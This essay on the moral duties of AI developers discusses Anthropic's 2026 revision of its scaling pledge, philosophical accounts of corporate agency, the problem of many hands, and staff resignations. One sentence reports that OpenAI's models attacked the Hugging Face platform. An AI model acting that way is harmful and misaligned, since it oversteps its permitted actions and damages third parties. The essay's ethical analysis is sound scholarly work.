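# Moral duties of organisations and the design of obligations for AI developers

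## What does it mean to say that an AI company has a duty?

The moral duties of AI developers are what companies that build artificial intelligence owe to other people, whether or not a law requires it. They are duties to keep promises, tell the truth, avoid causing harm, and hold back when a technology is too dangerous. Philosophers worked out these standards for individuals, and people disagree about whether and how they apply to companies.

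Much of the recent disagreement goes back to 24 February 2026, when Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude chatbot, rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company first published the policy in September 2023 to explain how it would handle the risk that its models (the trained systems underneath products such as chatbots) might contribute to a catastrophe. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment" that Anthropic would neither train nor release a model able to cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. If the safeguards fell behind, training would have to stop. The February 2026 version dropped that pledge. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME magazine that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone", and Futurism quoted him as seeing little sense in unilateral commitments (promises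 a company makes about its own conduct whatever its rivals do) "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Critics called this a broken promise. Karnofsky (2026), who had led the revision, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. A reader who writes as aysja answered that dropping the pledge broke "a meaningful promise" that people had relied on when they made career decisions. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in this, but that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who had promised what and who had planned around it.

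Did the company make the promise, or did the employees who talked about it? To whom did they make it? And if there was a promise, does it lapse when rivals carry on regardless?

### The companies and their safety frameworks

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, a September 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin names four leading US companies: Anthropic, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Google and xAI.

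A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities call for which safeguards. Anthropic published the first, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI, counts eleven other companies that have since adopted one. OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic's old framework used if-then rules. If a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree to make and use a biological weapon, then the company had to have stricter protections in place against misuse and against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone who copies them can use to run it). The pledge to pause applied if the company could not put those protections in place.

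Competition matters because the leading companies are so close together. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimates that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart and that Chinese models generally trail American ones by six to twelve months. A company that stopped for half a year could therefore fall well behind firms that kept going. Martin compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither party wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage.

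As of December 2026, Anthropic calls its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, a "voluntary framework". The policy also sets out stricter measures that the company recommends to the whole industry but will not promise to follow alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, but he now wants development to slow down and asks for legislation. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports that Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that, hours after Amodei's essay appeared, the heads of OpenAI proposed flexible limits on how far an AI system could surpass human intelligence.

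### Duty, law, policy and strategy

Companies and their critics use the word "commitment" to mean at least four things, and in much of the argument over the pledge, people shift from one meaning to another.

A moral duty binds a company whether or not the company has accepted it or anyone can enforce it. Suppose a developer discovers that its new model will guide a person with an ordinary science degree through making a biological weapon. The developer has a duty to the people who might die not to sell access to that model without safeguards. It would have this duty even in a country with no AI law, and even if it had never published a safety framework.

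Legal duties come from legislatures and courts, and a company cannot revise them when they become inconvenient. In announcing its new policy, for example, Anthropic (2026) lists California's SB 53 among the laws that require frontier developers to create and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A duty to publish a framework is not a duty to stop training, so a company can obey the law and still do wrong. Anthropic uses separate documents for legal requirements that its Responsible Scaling Policy does not cover.

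A policy is a rule or target that the company sets for itself. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal of building an in-house method for finding jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its safeguards. By 1 January 2027, the method was to do at least as well on chemical and biological weapons as all the outsiders in the company's reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met the goal on 6 October and took it off the list on 19 October. Anthropic chose the target, judged the result and removed the entry. This was not improper, since companies run on such rules, but nobody outside had the standing to insist on the goal or to object if the company had changed it. Williams and Freund worry that under the new transparency measures generally, Anthropic will be judging its own performance.

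The case for a strategy depends on whether it works. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company's good practices win it recruits and customers, and its rivals then copy them. He says that he asks new recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and that those companies soon take an interest in the practice. This may well be a clever strategy, but if the practice stopped attracting recruits, the company would lose this reason for keeping it, though it would still have any duty to do so.

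Anthropic's February announcement treats the pledge mostly as strategy. The company compares the results with its original "theory of change", its account of how the policy was supposed to improve matters. The policy pushed Anthropic to build stronger safeguards, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. But it did not produce agreement on when a model is dangerous, and governments moved slowly. These results bear on whether the pledge was a good idea, but they do not settle whether it was a promise. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes an observer who noticed that the two sides were arguing about different things, with critics tending to speak of promises and duties and defenders of consequences.

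The boundary between policy and promise is harder to draw, because what a company says about a policy can turn it into a promise to people who then rely on it. The Responsible Scaling Policy always allowed for revision, as even Oliver Habryka, one of the sharpest critics, accepts. But Habryka also says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast, like Odysseus, so that they could not give in later. When a sceptic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher there, replied that the conditions were "very clear". Hubinger has since said that he was describing the conditions as they stood and never claimed that they would not change.

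One commenter under Karnofsky's essay objected that nobody has committed to anything if they can change the commitment at any time. Either Anthropic's pledge was a commitment and the company broke it, or it was not and the company should not have used the word. Karnofsky argues that a completely new kind of risk policy was always going to change dramatically, and that he would never have agreed to a version in which only the details could change. But he also wishes the original had not given such a strong impression of unilateral commitment, which is quite a large concession. Williams and Freund, who are otherwise fairly sympathetic to the change, say that Anthropic failed to correct the impression. A company that knows people are taking its policy for a promise, and lets them go on doing so, is open to blame even if it never promised in the strict sense.

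### To whom the duty runs

A directed duty is one that a company owes to a particular person or group, so that failing in it wrongs them. If a developer tells its subscribers that it will delete their conversations and then keeps them, the subscribers have a complaint that other people who disapprove do not. They can demand that the company do as it said, release it from the duty, or expect an apology or a remedy if it fails. A general duty is not owed to anyone in particular. Perhaps a rich AI company ought to put some of its money into research on AI risk, but it would not wrong any particular researcher by funding someone else.

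Promises are the standard case of directed duties, which is why Karnofsky's request for specifics has some force. An employee who took a job because a manager told her that Anthropic would pause has a definite complaint, and so might a supporter who publicly defended the company on the same understanding. The public is in a stranger position. Anthropic called the pledge a public commitment, and the public would suffer the catastrophe, but most people never heard of the pledge and have no procedure for releasing the company from it. The person who receives a promise can also differ from the person it benefits, as when someone promises a dying friend to look after his children.

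The public's strongest claim against Anthropic probably rests on the company's duty not to endanger people, rather than on its promise. Anthropic had that duty before it published any policy, and could not revoke it by publishing another one.

That claim concerns a duty not to harm, which requires a company to refrain from doing something. A duty to benefit requires it to do some good or to prevent harm from other sources, for instance by sharing safety research with its competitors. Most people treat the first kind of duty as stricter. They think a person may not injure one stranger to protect two others, but need not give all her money to charity. Consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, mostly deny that the distinction matters in itself.

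The rewritten policy relies on this distinction without mentioning it. The old pledge concerned the danger from Anthropic's own models. In the current version, Anthropic argues that what matters to society is the total risk from all developers. It says that if one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. This argument is about preventing harm by others, and a consequentialist can accept it if the prediction is right. Anyone who thinks the duty not to harm is stricter than the duty to prevent harm by others will also want to know why the good Anthropic does by remaining a leading developer permits it to expose people to a danger it creates. The company's stated aim that the benefits of its models should exceed their costs to the world does not explain this.

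Whether a rival's conduct cancels a promise depends first on what the promise said. Someone who promises to help a friend move house unless it rains is free when it rains, but someone who promised without conditions has at most an excuse. The second version of Anthropic's policy contained a condition. If another developer passed one of the danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own. It would then acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund conclude that all the old commitments were conditional in principle. The blogger thezvi reads the clause as an exception for emergencies, very different from a statement that Anthropic would hold back only if everyone else did.

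The critics have the stronger argument here, because Anthropic did not invoke the clause. Karnofsky considers whether the company should have waited until it needed to invoke it. He leans against waiting, but says it would not obviously have been wrong. As late as July 2026 the company wrote that the situation it feared, a careful developer pausing while others pressed on, "has not yet arisen". So no rival's actions had released Anthropic from the pledge under the pledge's own terms. A later section discusses the separate question of whether competition can justify breaking a promise that still binds.

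### Breach and blame

A person can breach a duty without deserving blame. A woman who misses lunch with a friend because she is driving an injured stranger to hospital has done the right thing, and nobody blames her, yet she still owes her friend an explanation. Someone who breaches a duty without good reason may also be blameless if they have an excuse, such as being unable to know better.

Several of Anthropic's critics take a view of the first sort. Habryka thinks Anthropic was right to abandon the old policy, because it was unworkable, but that people should still hold the company to account. He thinks its main fault was publishing the policy at all, so the question of blame depends on what Anthropic could have known in 2023.

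Part of the answer favours the company, which seems to have made an honest mistake about a new science. Karnofsky says that he and others overestimated how clearly tests would reveal danger. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on its stricter protections because it could no longer make a good case that the risk of helping weapon-makers was low. More than nine months later, after considerable effort that included a randomised controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. The same excuse is much weaker for competition, because the people who designed these policies foresaw that problem. METR, the nonprofit with which Karnofsky developed the idea of such policies, asked in its first post on the subject what would happen if they slowed down the companies that adopted them while others rushed ahead. It proposed including an escape clause and being open about using it.

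Anthropic deserves some credit for announcing the change before it had to act on it. Williams and Freund, whose first reaction was rather negative, came to think it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that the company would not follow in practice. This honesty lowers the blame for how a company breaks a promise, but it doesn't settle who should take the remaining blame. Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, more than a year after the first version of the policy. If the promise was the company's, his absence in 2023 makes no difference to whether it bound the organisation he later helped to steer, but his absence may matter a great deal if the promise belonged only to the people who made it.

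## Can an organisation have duties, or only the people in it?

A country's debts survive a change of government because they belong to the country, not to the ministers who signed for them. Similarly, a company's promises can outlast its managers only if the company itself can make promises.

People say that companies have intentions, for example that Microsoft intends to raise its profits. List points out in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that this might just be shorthand for what the company's managers intend. Philosophers who think it is more than shorthand call such an organisation a group agent, meaning that it forms and acts on its own judgements through its procedures, and that these can differ from its members' judgements. A group agent is also a moral agent only if it can have duties and deserve blame for failing in them.

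### From organisation chart to moral agent

The American philosopher Peter French began the modern debate with *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979). He argued that every company has an internal decision structure with two parts: an organisation chart, which sets out who holds which position and who answers to whom, and rules for recognising when a decision counts as the company's. For example, an AI company acts when its release committee approves early access to a model by the proper procedure and in line with company policy, but a sales manager who slips a friend early access is acting on her own.

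French took from Donald Davidson, a philosopher of action, the idea that an event is somebody's action if they did it intentionally under at least one description. One committee member may vote for release to please her boss and another because he wants to go home. Under the company's decision structure, their votes also count as the company releasing a model to win customers, and that can be the company's reason even if none of them voted for that reason. Critics objected that real decisions often bypass the official structure, as when a chief executive overrules the safety committee with a phone call. That is a good reason not to infer a company's intentions from its organisation chart, but informal habits can also form a decision structure.

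Christian List and Philip Pettit, whose book *Group Agency* appeared in 2011, start from a less demanding idea of what an agent is. Pettit's example in *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation* is a robot six inches high that rolls around a table and stands fallen bottles upright. It is an agent because it has a purpose, detects its surroundings and mostly acts on what it detects to serve that purpose. List argues that companies meet the same standard. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as pursuing goals in the light of beliefs, and if a good explanation needs a property, there is provisional reason to think the property is real, as with gravity. Pedestrians on a street don't meet the standard, and neither do workers on strike, who pursue a goal together without forming an agent over and above themselves.

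By List's test, a company is an agent in the same sense that a cat is. List says moral agency requires more, and a firm that pursued only profit would easily pass his test.

Pettit thinks speech makes the difference. He calls companies "conversable" because they can use words to commit themselves. When someone asks a woman whether she is coming to a party, she usually makes up her mind and says she'll be there, rather than forecasting what she will do from her past behaviour. If she had only made a forecast, she could excuse her absence by saying she had misread her own intentions. She loses that excuse by saying she has made up her mind, though she can still say she changed it. If she promised to come, she loses both excuses. People accept losing these excuses because it makes their words worth relying on.

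Companies do the same through spokespeople. Officers who sign a loan agreement under the company's rules settle whether the company intends to repay, rather than estimating it. Unhappy shareholders therefore cannot say afterwards that the officers misread the company's intention.

On this account, the dispute over Anthropic's pledge is about whether the company promised or only stated an intention. Karnofsky's defence, that Anthropic changed its mind for good reasons, is open to it only if it didn't promise. Pettit's view also helps identify who made any promise. People with authority to speak for Anthropic issued the published policy, so any commitment in it was the company's. The private assurances that Habryka remembers count as Anthropic's only if the employees who gave them had authority to speak for it, or if the company knowingly let people think they did.

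Pettit holds that an agent can be blamed only if it faced a serious choice, could judge the options by common standards, and could act on that judgement. He thinks companies meet all these conditions. A company could hardly claim to be unable to tell whether selling poisoned food is wrong, because it would need the concept of wrongness to say so. It might at first plead that it could not police its own employees, but it can set up better controls, so it cannot use that excuse indefinitely. A sceptic will answer that only the press officer who speaks for the company has the concept of wrongness. Pettit therefore has to show that some judgements belong to the company itself, and he and List use a puzzle about voting to do this.

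### A release committee of three

Suppose a company releases a model only if its tests were adequate and its safeguards hold. Ruth, Omar and Jan decide by majority.

| | Were the tests adequate? | Do the safeguards hold? | Release the model? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ruth | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Omar | Yes | No | No |
| Jan | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member has reasoned well. But if the committee adopts the majority view on every question, the company's position is that the tests were adequate, that the safeguards work, that these two things are enough for release, and that it should not release the model. The company then cannot coherently explain to a customer what is wrong with the model.

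List and Pettit proved in 2002 that on linked questions like these, no voting rule can guarantee complete and consistent results if it accepts every combination of consistent individual opinions, gives all members equal weight, and settles each question in the same way from the votes on that question alone. Real committees therefore have to give up at least one of these properties. They can vote on the two conditions and let the answer follow, but then the company releases the model against the judgement of Omar and Jan. They can vote only on release, but then the company does not release the model and nobody can say on its behalf which condition the model failed. Or they can do what Pettit calls a straw vote, checking after each vote whether the result fits what they have already decided and looking for a compromise if it does not.

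If the committee compromises by refusing release and recording that the safeguards do not hold, the company's judgement is consistent, but Ruth and Jan both believe that the safeguards do hold. Any consistent set of answers to the three questions contains at least one that most of the committee rejects.

The committee can even release a model that all three members think should be held back. If there is a third condition, that the model's weights are safe from theft, and each member doubts a different condition, each condition passes by two votes to one. A committee that votes on conditions will then release the model. Since no member judged the model fit for release, it seems that only the company did.

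This is what Pettit means when he says that a company can have a mind of its own. He is arguing against Thomas Hobbes, who thought that every organisation gets its mind from a ruler or from a mechanical count of votes. Members who notice an inconsistency and repair it are making up the company's mind without relying on either.

The example proves less than it may seem to. A result that matches nobody's opinion is not necessarily a judgement, since a market price may match no trader's estimate and markets do not think. Pettit answers that a company, unlike a market, has a structure for noticing and correcting conflicts. That is a real difference, but a sceptic can still describe the example as three people applying a rule. The argument also covers only some companies, because Pettit accepts that an organisation with one all-powerful spokesperson relies on that person's mind. A company whose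 founder decides everything therefore has a weaker claim to be a group agent, and its founder bears correspondingly more responsibility. Finally, consistency is no evidence of conscience, since a committee could follow all the right steps without caring whether the model kills people.

### Who acts, who feels and who pays

In *Why Corporations Are Not Morally Responsible for Anything They Do* (1983), a reply to French, Manuel Velasquez argued that a person is responsible for an act when she forms the intention and carries it out through a body she directly controls. French attributes the intention to the company, but an engineer publishes the model, so no single agent both intended the act and performed it. David Rönnegard's 2013 version of the objection is that a company never controls its own actions, because its decisions always take effect through a person who could refuse.

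Pettit can accept that the engineer could have refused. On his account, the employee controls whether she plays her part, and the company controls, through its procedures, how likely such failures are, so both can be responsible. This seems right about control, but it doesn't fully answer Velasquez, who wants to know what the company does that its members do not do for it. Stephanie Collins, in *Organizations as Wrongdoers* (2023), answers that members are parts of the organisation, roughly as a hand is part of a person. When the engineer publishes the model in her role, the company acts through one of its parts, and there is no separate agent that needs its own body.

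A company also feels no guilt. Many philosophers tie responsibility to emotions such as guilt and resentment, and doubt that anything incapable of guilt can understand blame. *Corporate Crocodile Tears?* (2017), by Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess, argues that a company can have states with the same effects as guilt. A person who feels guilty recognises that she did wrong, cares about having done it, becomes readier to make amends, and acts differently in future. After a harmful release, a company can establish what went wrong, admit fault, pay the victims and change its release rules, and these changes can outlast everyone who worked on them. In *Does the Machine Need a Ghost?* (2018), Hess went further and argued that a company could, without being conscious, satisfy a series of increasingly strict accounts of what Immanuel Kant required of a moral agent. The strictest requires the ability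 to act out of respect for the moral law.

Organisations can easily produce apologies, so the case for corporate guilt has to rest on lasting changes. Collins doubts that even the right behaviour is enough. In *I, Volkswagen* (2022), she argued that people do not blame robots, however complicated, because blame requires moral self-awareness, which robots lack. In her view, a company has this self-awareness through its members. Under the right conditions, the awareness of an employee acting in her role can count as the company's awareness of what it has done. Hess and Collins cannot both be right about consciousness. If Hess is right, a sufficiently capable machine might be a moral agent too, and List tentatively accepts that this could be true of some artificial systems.

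Another objection accepts the argument but draws an awkward conclusion from it. John Hasnas, a legal scholar and philosopher, argued that if companies satisfy Pettit's conditions for moral agency, then in a liberal democracy they should have the right to vote. *Zombies Incorporated* revives a similar, older argument, which relies on the idea that ordinary agents deserve a kind of moral concern that corporate agents do not. Pettit responds that companies are persons only in a functional sense and have no moral status. He finds the idea in a document of 1246 in which Pope Innocent IV told the University of Paris, in effect, that it was a person but could not go to hell. This separation of agency from moral status is easier to defend than Hasnas allows. A baby deserves a great deal of concern but has no duties, because it can suffer but cannot answer for its actions. A company may be able to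 answer for its actions without being able to suffer.

Hasnas has a stronger point about punishment. Shareholders, and perhaps employees and customers, pay for a company's fine, and most of them did nothing wrong. Prison also hurts a criminal's family, but it does punish the criminal, whereas a fine may hurt only these people and not the company itself. This is a reason not to punish companies to make them suffer, but it is not a reason to deny that they have duties, or that they ought to apologise to and compensate the people they harm. Pettit himself leaves criminal responsibility aside.

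*From Trust to Corporate Agency*, a 2026 paper by Tallant and Pouryousefi, reports that philosophers generally hold that only a moral agent can be trusted in the full sense. A passenger may rely on a lift, but she does not feel betrayed when it stops between floors. The paper argues that because people speak and behave as if they trust companies, they are already treating companies as moral agents. Tallant and Pouryousefi's earlier work, which Toronto Metropolitan University summarises, drew on empirical research to argue that people's anger at institutions shows trust in the institution as distinct from the people in it. The supporters who felt that Anthropic had let them down fit this description. This is good evidence of what people believe about companies, but weaker evidence that the belief is true, since people might be trusting the managers without realising it, or might be mistaken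 about companies.

Morrison, Mota and Wilhelm, in *A Second-Personal Account of Corporate Moral Agency*, also focus on relationships, but in a different way. They require that a company be able to recognise the authority that other moral agents have in relation to it. Suppose a developer said it would delete a subscriber's conversations, and she demands that it do so. The company meets the requirement if it can treat her demand as a reason to act, and not just as a risk to its reputation. Many companies plainly can, at least some of the time, and that is enough for them to have duties, whether or not they can feel bad about failing in them.

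### How the company's duty reaches its staff

A company can do its duty only if particular people do particular things. In her earlier book *Group Duties* (2019), Collins proposed that when an organisation has a duty, its members have duties to use their roles with the aim of getting the organisation to fulfil it. If an AI company must not release a model without working safeguards, the tester has to report what she found, the manager has to pass it on without softening it, and the committee has to read it. The duty requires very little of the canteen staff, because their role gives them almost no influence over releases.

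When many people contribute to a decision in many ways, it is hard to say who is responsible if it goes wrong. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in 1980, writing about government officials. He preferred to ask of each person whether what she did or failed to do contributed to the result, and whether she acted in ignorance or under compulsion. He rejected both blaming whoever is at the top, because others may have had the real influence, and blaming the whole group, because that hides the differences between its members.

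More than one party can bear this kind of blame in full. If two people steal a piano together, each is fully guilty of the theft. Similarly, Pettit thinks a company can be fully to blame for selling contaminated food while negligent employees are to blame for their own parts in it.

*A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) gives an unusually clear picture of many hands inside an AI company. Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, came to lead an internal research infrastructure team, and left around the end of August 2026, partly because of doubts that the world was better off for the company's existence. According to Zarkesh, Anthropic at first wondered whether it should do capabilities research (work that makes models more powerful) at all, then meant to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to see pushing the frontier as desirable. Zarkesh describes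 the staff as altruistic and the founding premise as sincere, and credits the company with real sacrifices. But Anthropic justified racing by saying that it could not trust its rivals to lead. This created a troubling incentive to distrust them, which nobody needed to have intended, because thinking better of the rivals meant thinking worse of one's own work.

This is one former employee's interpretation, and people who leave have their own reasons to believe they were right to leave. But if it is even roughly correct, it complicates the excuse of ignorance. Zarkesh understood the extent of this motivated reasoning only after leaving, during hundreds of conversations with outsiders. An employee who suspects that everyone around her shares the same bias should probably talk to some outsiders before she resigns.

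Jacob Coxon's resignation on 8 September 2026 drew far more attention. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model acquires most of its basic abilities. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports his claim that neither company was acting responsibly. He said that OpenAI staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, and that Anthropic staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first". Two senior colleagues at Anthropic publicly agreed with parts of what he said but stayed at the company. Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, which means ensuring that AI systems far more capable than people act as people intend. Samuel Marks,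 who leads another research team there, wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Marks said he was speaking for himself and not for Anthropic, so in Pettit's terms his statement did not commit the company.

Employees who think their company is doing wrong can object, report it or leave. Objecting is the least burdensome of these, and almost anyone can do it. In July, according to The National's *'AI could kill us all'* (2026), more than 1,100 staff at leading AI firms signed a petition asking the US government to support a way of deliberately pacing AI development (Nolan puts the number above 1,300). Omar and Jan, who opposed the release but lost under the committee's procedure, also have a duty to object. They should at least put their reasons on record and press for a better procedure.

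A duty to report arises when a company is hiding something that outsiders need to know. In Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, Coxon says he is not a whistleblower because he gave away no secrets and only said in public what AI researchers say to one another. That seems a fair description, and it makes his case one of objecting and leaving rather than reporting.

Whether someone has a duty to leave depends a good deal on what her work does. Coxon's research made models more capable, so if the companies were gambling with people's lives, he was helping them do it. The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* reports that he moved to safety research a week before he resigned but did not find it enough. Hubinger leads research on alignment, and someone in that position can reasonably think that leaving would make the danger worse. But safety research also helps a company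 carry on by making its next model easier to defend, so doing that work does not by itself justify staying. Someone who puts the risk of extinction above one in ten needs a better reason to stay than that her own part is small.

Pettit lists fear of losing one's job among the excuses that often deserve acceptance. Coxon left two months before his equity was due to vest, and Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he gave it up. Few people could demand that of an employee with a family and no savings, though the excuse is weaker for well-paid researchers whom other companies would hire within the week. People also commonly argue that leaving changes nothing because somebody else will take the job. A later section discusses that argument in full, but Coxon's case is at least some evidence against it. Within days of his resignation, the heads of rival companies had agreed that development should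 slow down. His resignation clearly had some effect, though it was not the only cause, since OpenAI's models had attacked the research platform Hugging Face that summer and a letter from staff was already circulating.

### If only people have duties

Even if Velasquez and Rönnegard are right that only the people in an organisation can have duties, the directors of an AI company still have a duty not to approve a dangerous release, and its engineers still have a duty not to conceal a failed test. Sceptics about corporate duties often care a great deal about these individual ones, and one of their worries is that blaming the company lets the guilty individuals escape blame.

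Promises would be harder to carry over. Karnofsky made no pledge in 2023, and on the sceptics' view he inherited none. But he took up a position in which he could affect people who had relied on a pledge, and that brings duties. A doctor who takes over a colleague's patients cannot ignore the treatment they were told to expect just because someone else told them. If she has good reason to change it, she should warn them and help those who arranged their lives around the old plan. The sceptic can ask the same of a company's new managers. But the sceptic cannot say that the people who relied on the pledge have a claim against Anthropic itself, which remains the same organisation when its managers change.

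Some blame may also remain after each individual's share has been counted. Take the committee that released a model although every member opposed release and followed the rules, and suppose that the model then helps someone to kill people. French and Patricia Werhane both held that a company's responsibility sometimes cannot be divided among individuals even in principle, a thesis that Garrett (1989) called "unredistributable" responsibility. Pettit adds a practical worry that excusing every individual without blaming the company gives people who want to do something harmful a reason to incorporate. Hasnas thinks this worry is imaginary, because society can hold individuals responsible if they did wrong, and there is nothing to punish if none of them did.

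The committee example suggests that both of them overlook the person who chose a procedure that could lead to the release of a model nobody wanted to release, and the others who kept it. In 2014, Thompson returned to the problem of many hands and argued for giving more attention to people's responsibility for the design of their organisations. This lets us assign much of the blame that seemed to belong to nobody, provided that the designers could have foreseen the problem. It doesn't let us assign all of it, because a bad procedure may have developed by accident over many years. The case for blaming the company is strongest then, though a court can make the company pay compensation without deciding whether it is a moral agent.

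Some sceptics would rather not describe companies' responsibilities in moral terms. *Corporate social responsibility and the supposed moral agency of corporations* argues that treating companies as moral agents is a mistake, and that this mistake explains why appeals to their social responsibility achieve so little. It adds that such responsibility might work better as a political goal. That is a reason to want laws, but someone inside the company still has to decide what to do before those laws are passed.

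Good design matters on either view, because it makes companies better moral agents if they are agents at all, and otherwise helps the people in them do what they should. *Group Agency and Egalitarian Corporate Structure* (2026) uses evidence from sociology and research on organisations to argue that List and Pettit's own theory favours egalitarian companies. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi quotes the view of David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before resigning in autumn 2026, that people need to look beyond specific rules and laws to the culture of the companies.

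Ruth, Omar and Jan could start with a smaller step. When a wrong release could kill people and a wrong delay would lose a few weeks of sales, they should vote on the release as well as on each condition, and hold the model back unless it passes every vote. They would sometimes be unable to say which condition had failed, but they could say that two of them had serious doubts, and send both doubts to the people who ran the tests and built the safeguards. A later section covers the boards, trusts and reporting channels that might make a rule like this hard to abandon.

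## Should a company be judged by the standards we use for a person?

A company's duties, if it has any, might be laxer or stricter than a person's. Most people accept that some jobs change what a person may do. A defence lawyer may argue for a client she believes is guilty, and a judge may not favour her own brother. Role morality is the view that some positions carry permissions and duties that private individuals lack. People who accept it for lawyers and judges disagree about whether it covers companies, and about what it would let companies do.

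### Arguments for a separate standard

In *Ruthlessness in Public Life*, which is mainly about governments, Thomas Nagel compares a poor man who takes a rich man's wallet at gunpoint with a government that withholds part of the rich man's salary, under threat of prison, and spends it on food stamps for the poor man. Nagel thinks the robbery is wrong and the tax is legitimate. He also thinks nobody could break the tax system down into individual acts that private morality would allow.

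Nagel explains the difference between private and institutional morality by separating concern for what happens from concern for what one does. In private life, the second concern protects other people by forbidding harm to them even for a good result. It also protects the person acting, who has a life of her own and need not spend every evening working for the general good. Because institutions have no private lives, Nagel concludes that they should give more weight to results and treat people more impartially, and that some limits on their methods are weaker. The strongest limits remain. A government may not torture or massacre people, however large the benefit, and signing a contract with the Mafia does not give anyone a duty to kill indebted gamblers.

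This does little to excuse companies. A government may use force partly because voters can remove it and courts protect people's rights against it. Nagel extends his argument to some degree to universities, political parties and charities, but he doesn't mention firms, and the public cannot vote out the board of an AI company. The stricter part of his argument, that an institution has no private life to protect, fits a company best. He also warns that people treat officials who don't enrich themselves as morally clean, whatever else they do in office. A chief executive who gives away her fortune can likewise still wrong people by releasing an unsafe model.

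In *Is Business Bluffing Ethical?* (Harvard Business Review, 1968), Albert Carr compared business to poker. He thought it proper for a player to bluff a friend out of the winnings from a good hand. He argued that business likewise has its own ethics, which outsiders should not judge by the morality of private life. In his view, people in business act correctly as long as they obey the law.

The comparison with poker works for some bluffs. A start-up that falsely tells a chip supplier it can't pay any more does not wrong the supplier, since the supplier is probably bluffing too. But poker players choose to sit down, know the rules, and can lose only what they bet. A patient whose hospital buys an AI system to read scans has not agreed to play. Most people also can't leave business the way they could leave a card game, because they have to earn a living and buy food.

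In *A Friedman doctrine* (1970), the economist Milton Friedman argues that managers should make as much money as possible within the basic rules of society, including "those embodied in ethical custom", and he rules out deception and fraud. He is often misremembered as saying that companies may do anything for profit. He reasons that a manager works for the owners. If she spends the company's money on a social cause, at the expense of shareholders, customers or staff, she is in effect taxing them and deciding how to spend the proceeds, though nobody elected her. He adds that she probably doesn't know how to spend the money well, because running a company does not make her an expert on inflation or poverty.

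This argument is good against a manager who gives company money to her favourite causes, but weaker as a case for letting a company harm people. A shareholder has no right to poison a river, so she can't hire a manager to poison it for her. Friedman counts spending to reduce pollution beyond what the law or the company's interest requires as one of these private taxes. But a company that dumps its waste harms neighbours who never voted for it, which looks more like taxation without representation than buying a filter does.

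Friedman's point about ignorance also applies less to an AI developer deciding whether its own model is safe than to a manager trying to cure inflation. The developer usually knows more about the model than anyone else, though it may still know too little. Friedman also allows owners to set up a corporation for another purpose, such as running a hospital, and says its manager should then serve that purpose. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose that directors must weigh against shareholders' interests. Investors who bought shares on those terms can hardly object when its managers take that purpose seriously.

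The political philosopher John Rawls proposed a division of labour between institutions and individuals. His principles of justice apply to what he called the basic structure of society, which includes its constitution, property law and tax system. *Institutions and Social Justice* explains that individuals mostly have to comply with just institutions and support them, and are not themselves responsible for lessening inequality. Farrelly (2005), in *Dualism, Incentives and the Demands of Rawlsian Justice*, calls this position dualism because it holds that designing institutions and deciding how to behave need different kinds of principle at the most basic level.

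Rawls grouped firms with churches and universities, which pursue their own aims within the rules. An AI company that paid its taxes and obeyed just laws would therefore not have to set its prices so as to reduce inequality. This view is attractive because a company could not plan anything if it had to solve every social problem first. But it depends on just rules being in place, and a company whose technology has developed faster than the law cannot count on that.

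### One set of principles

Liam Murphy (1998), in *Institutions and the Demands of Justice*, rejects dualism. He argues that the basic principles for designing institutions apply equally to personal conduct. Dividing the work is still useful, because it lightens the burden on individuals. It is much easier for a taxpayer to pay a bill than to find the people who need help and decide how much to give each of them. But the tax matters because those people matter. If the tax office collapsed, a rich taxpayer could not say that his only duty had been to support the tax office and that the poor were no longer his concern. (How much he must do when other taxpayers do nothing is a separate question, which Murphy also addressed and which a later section takes up.)

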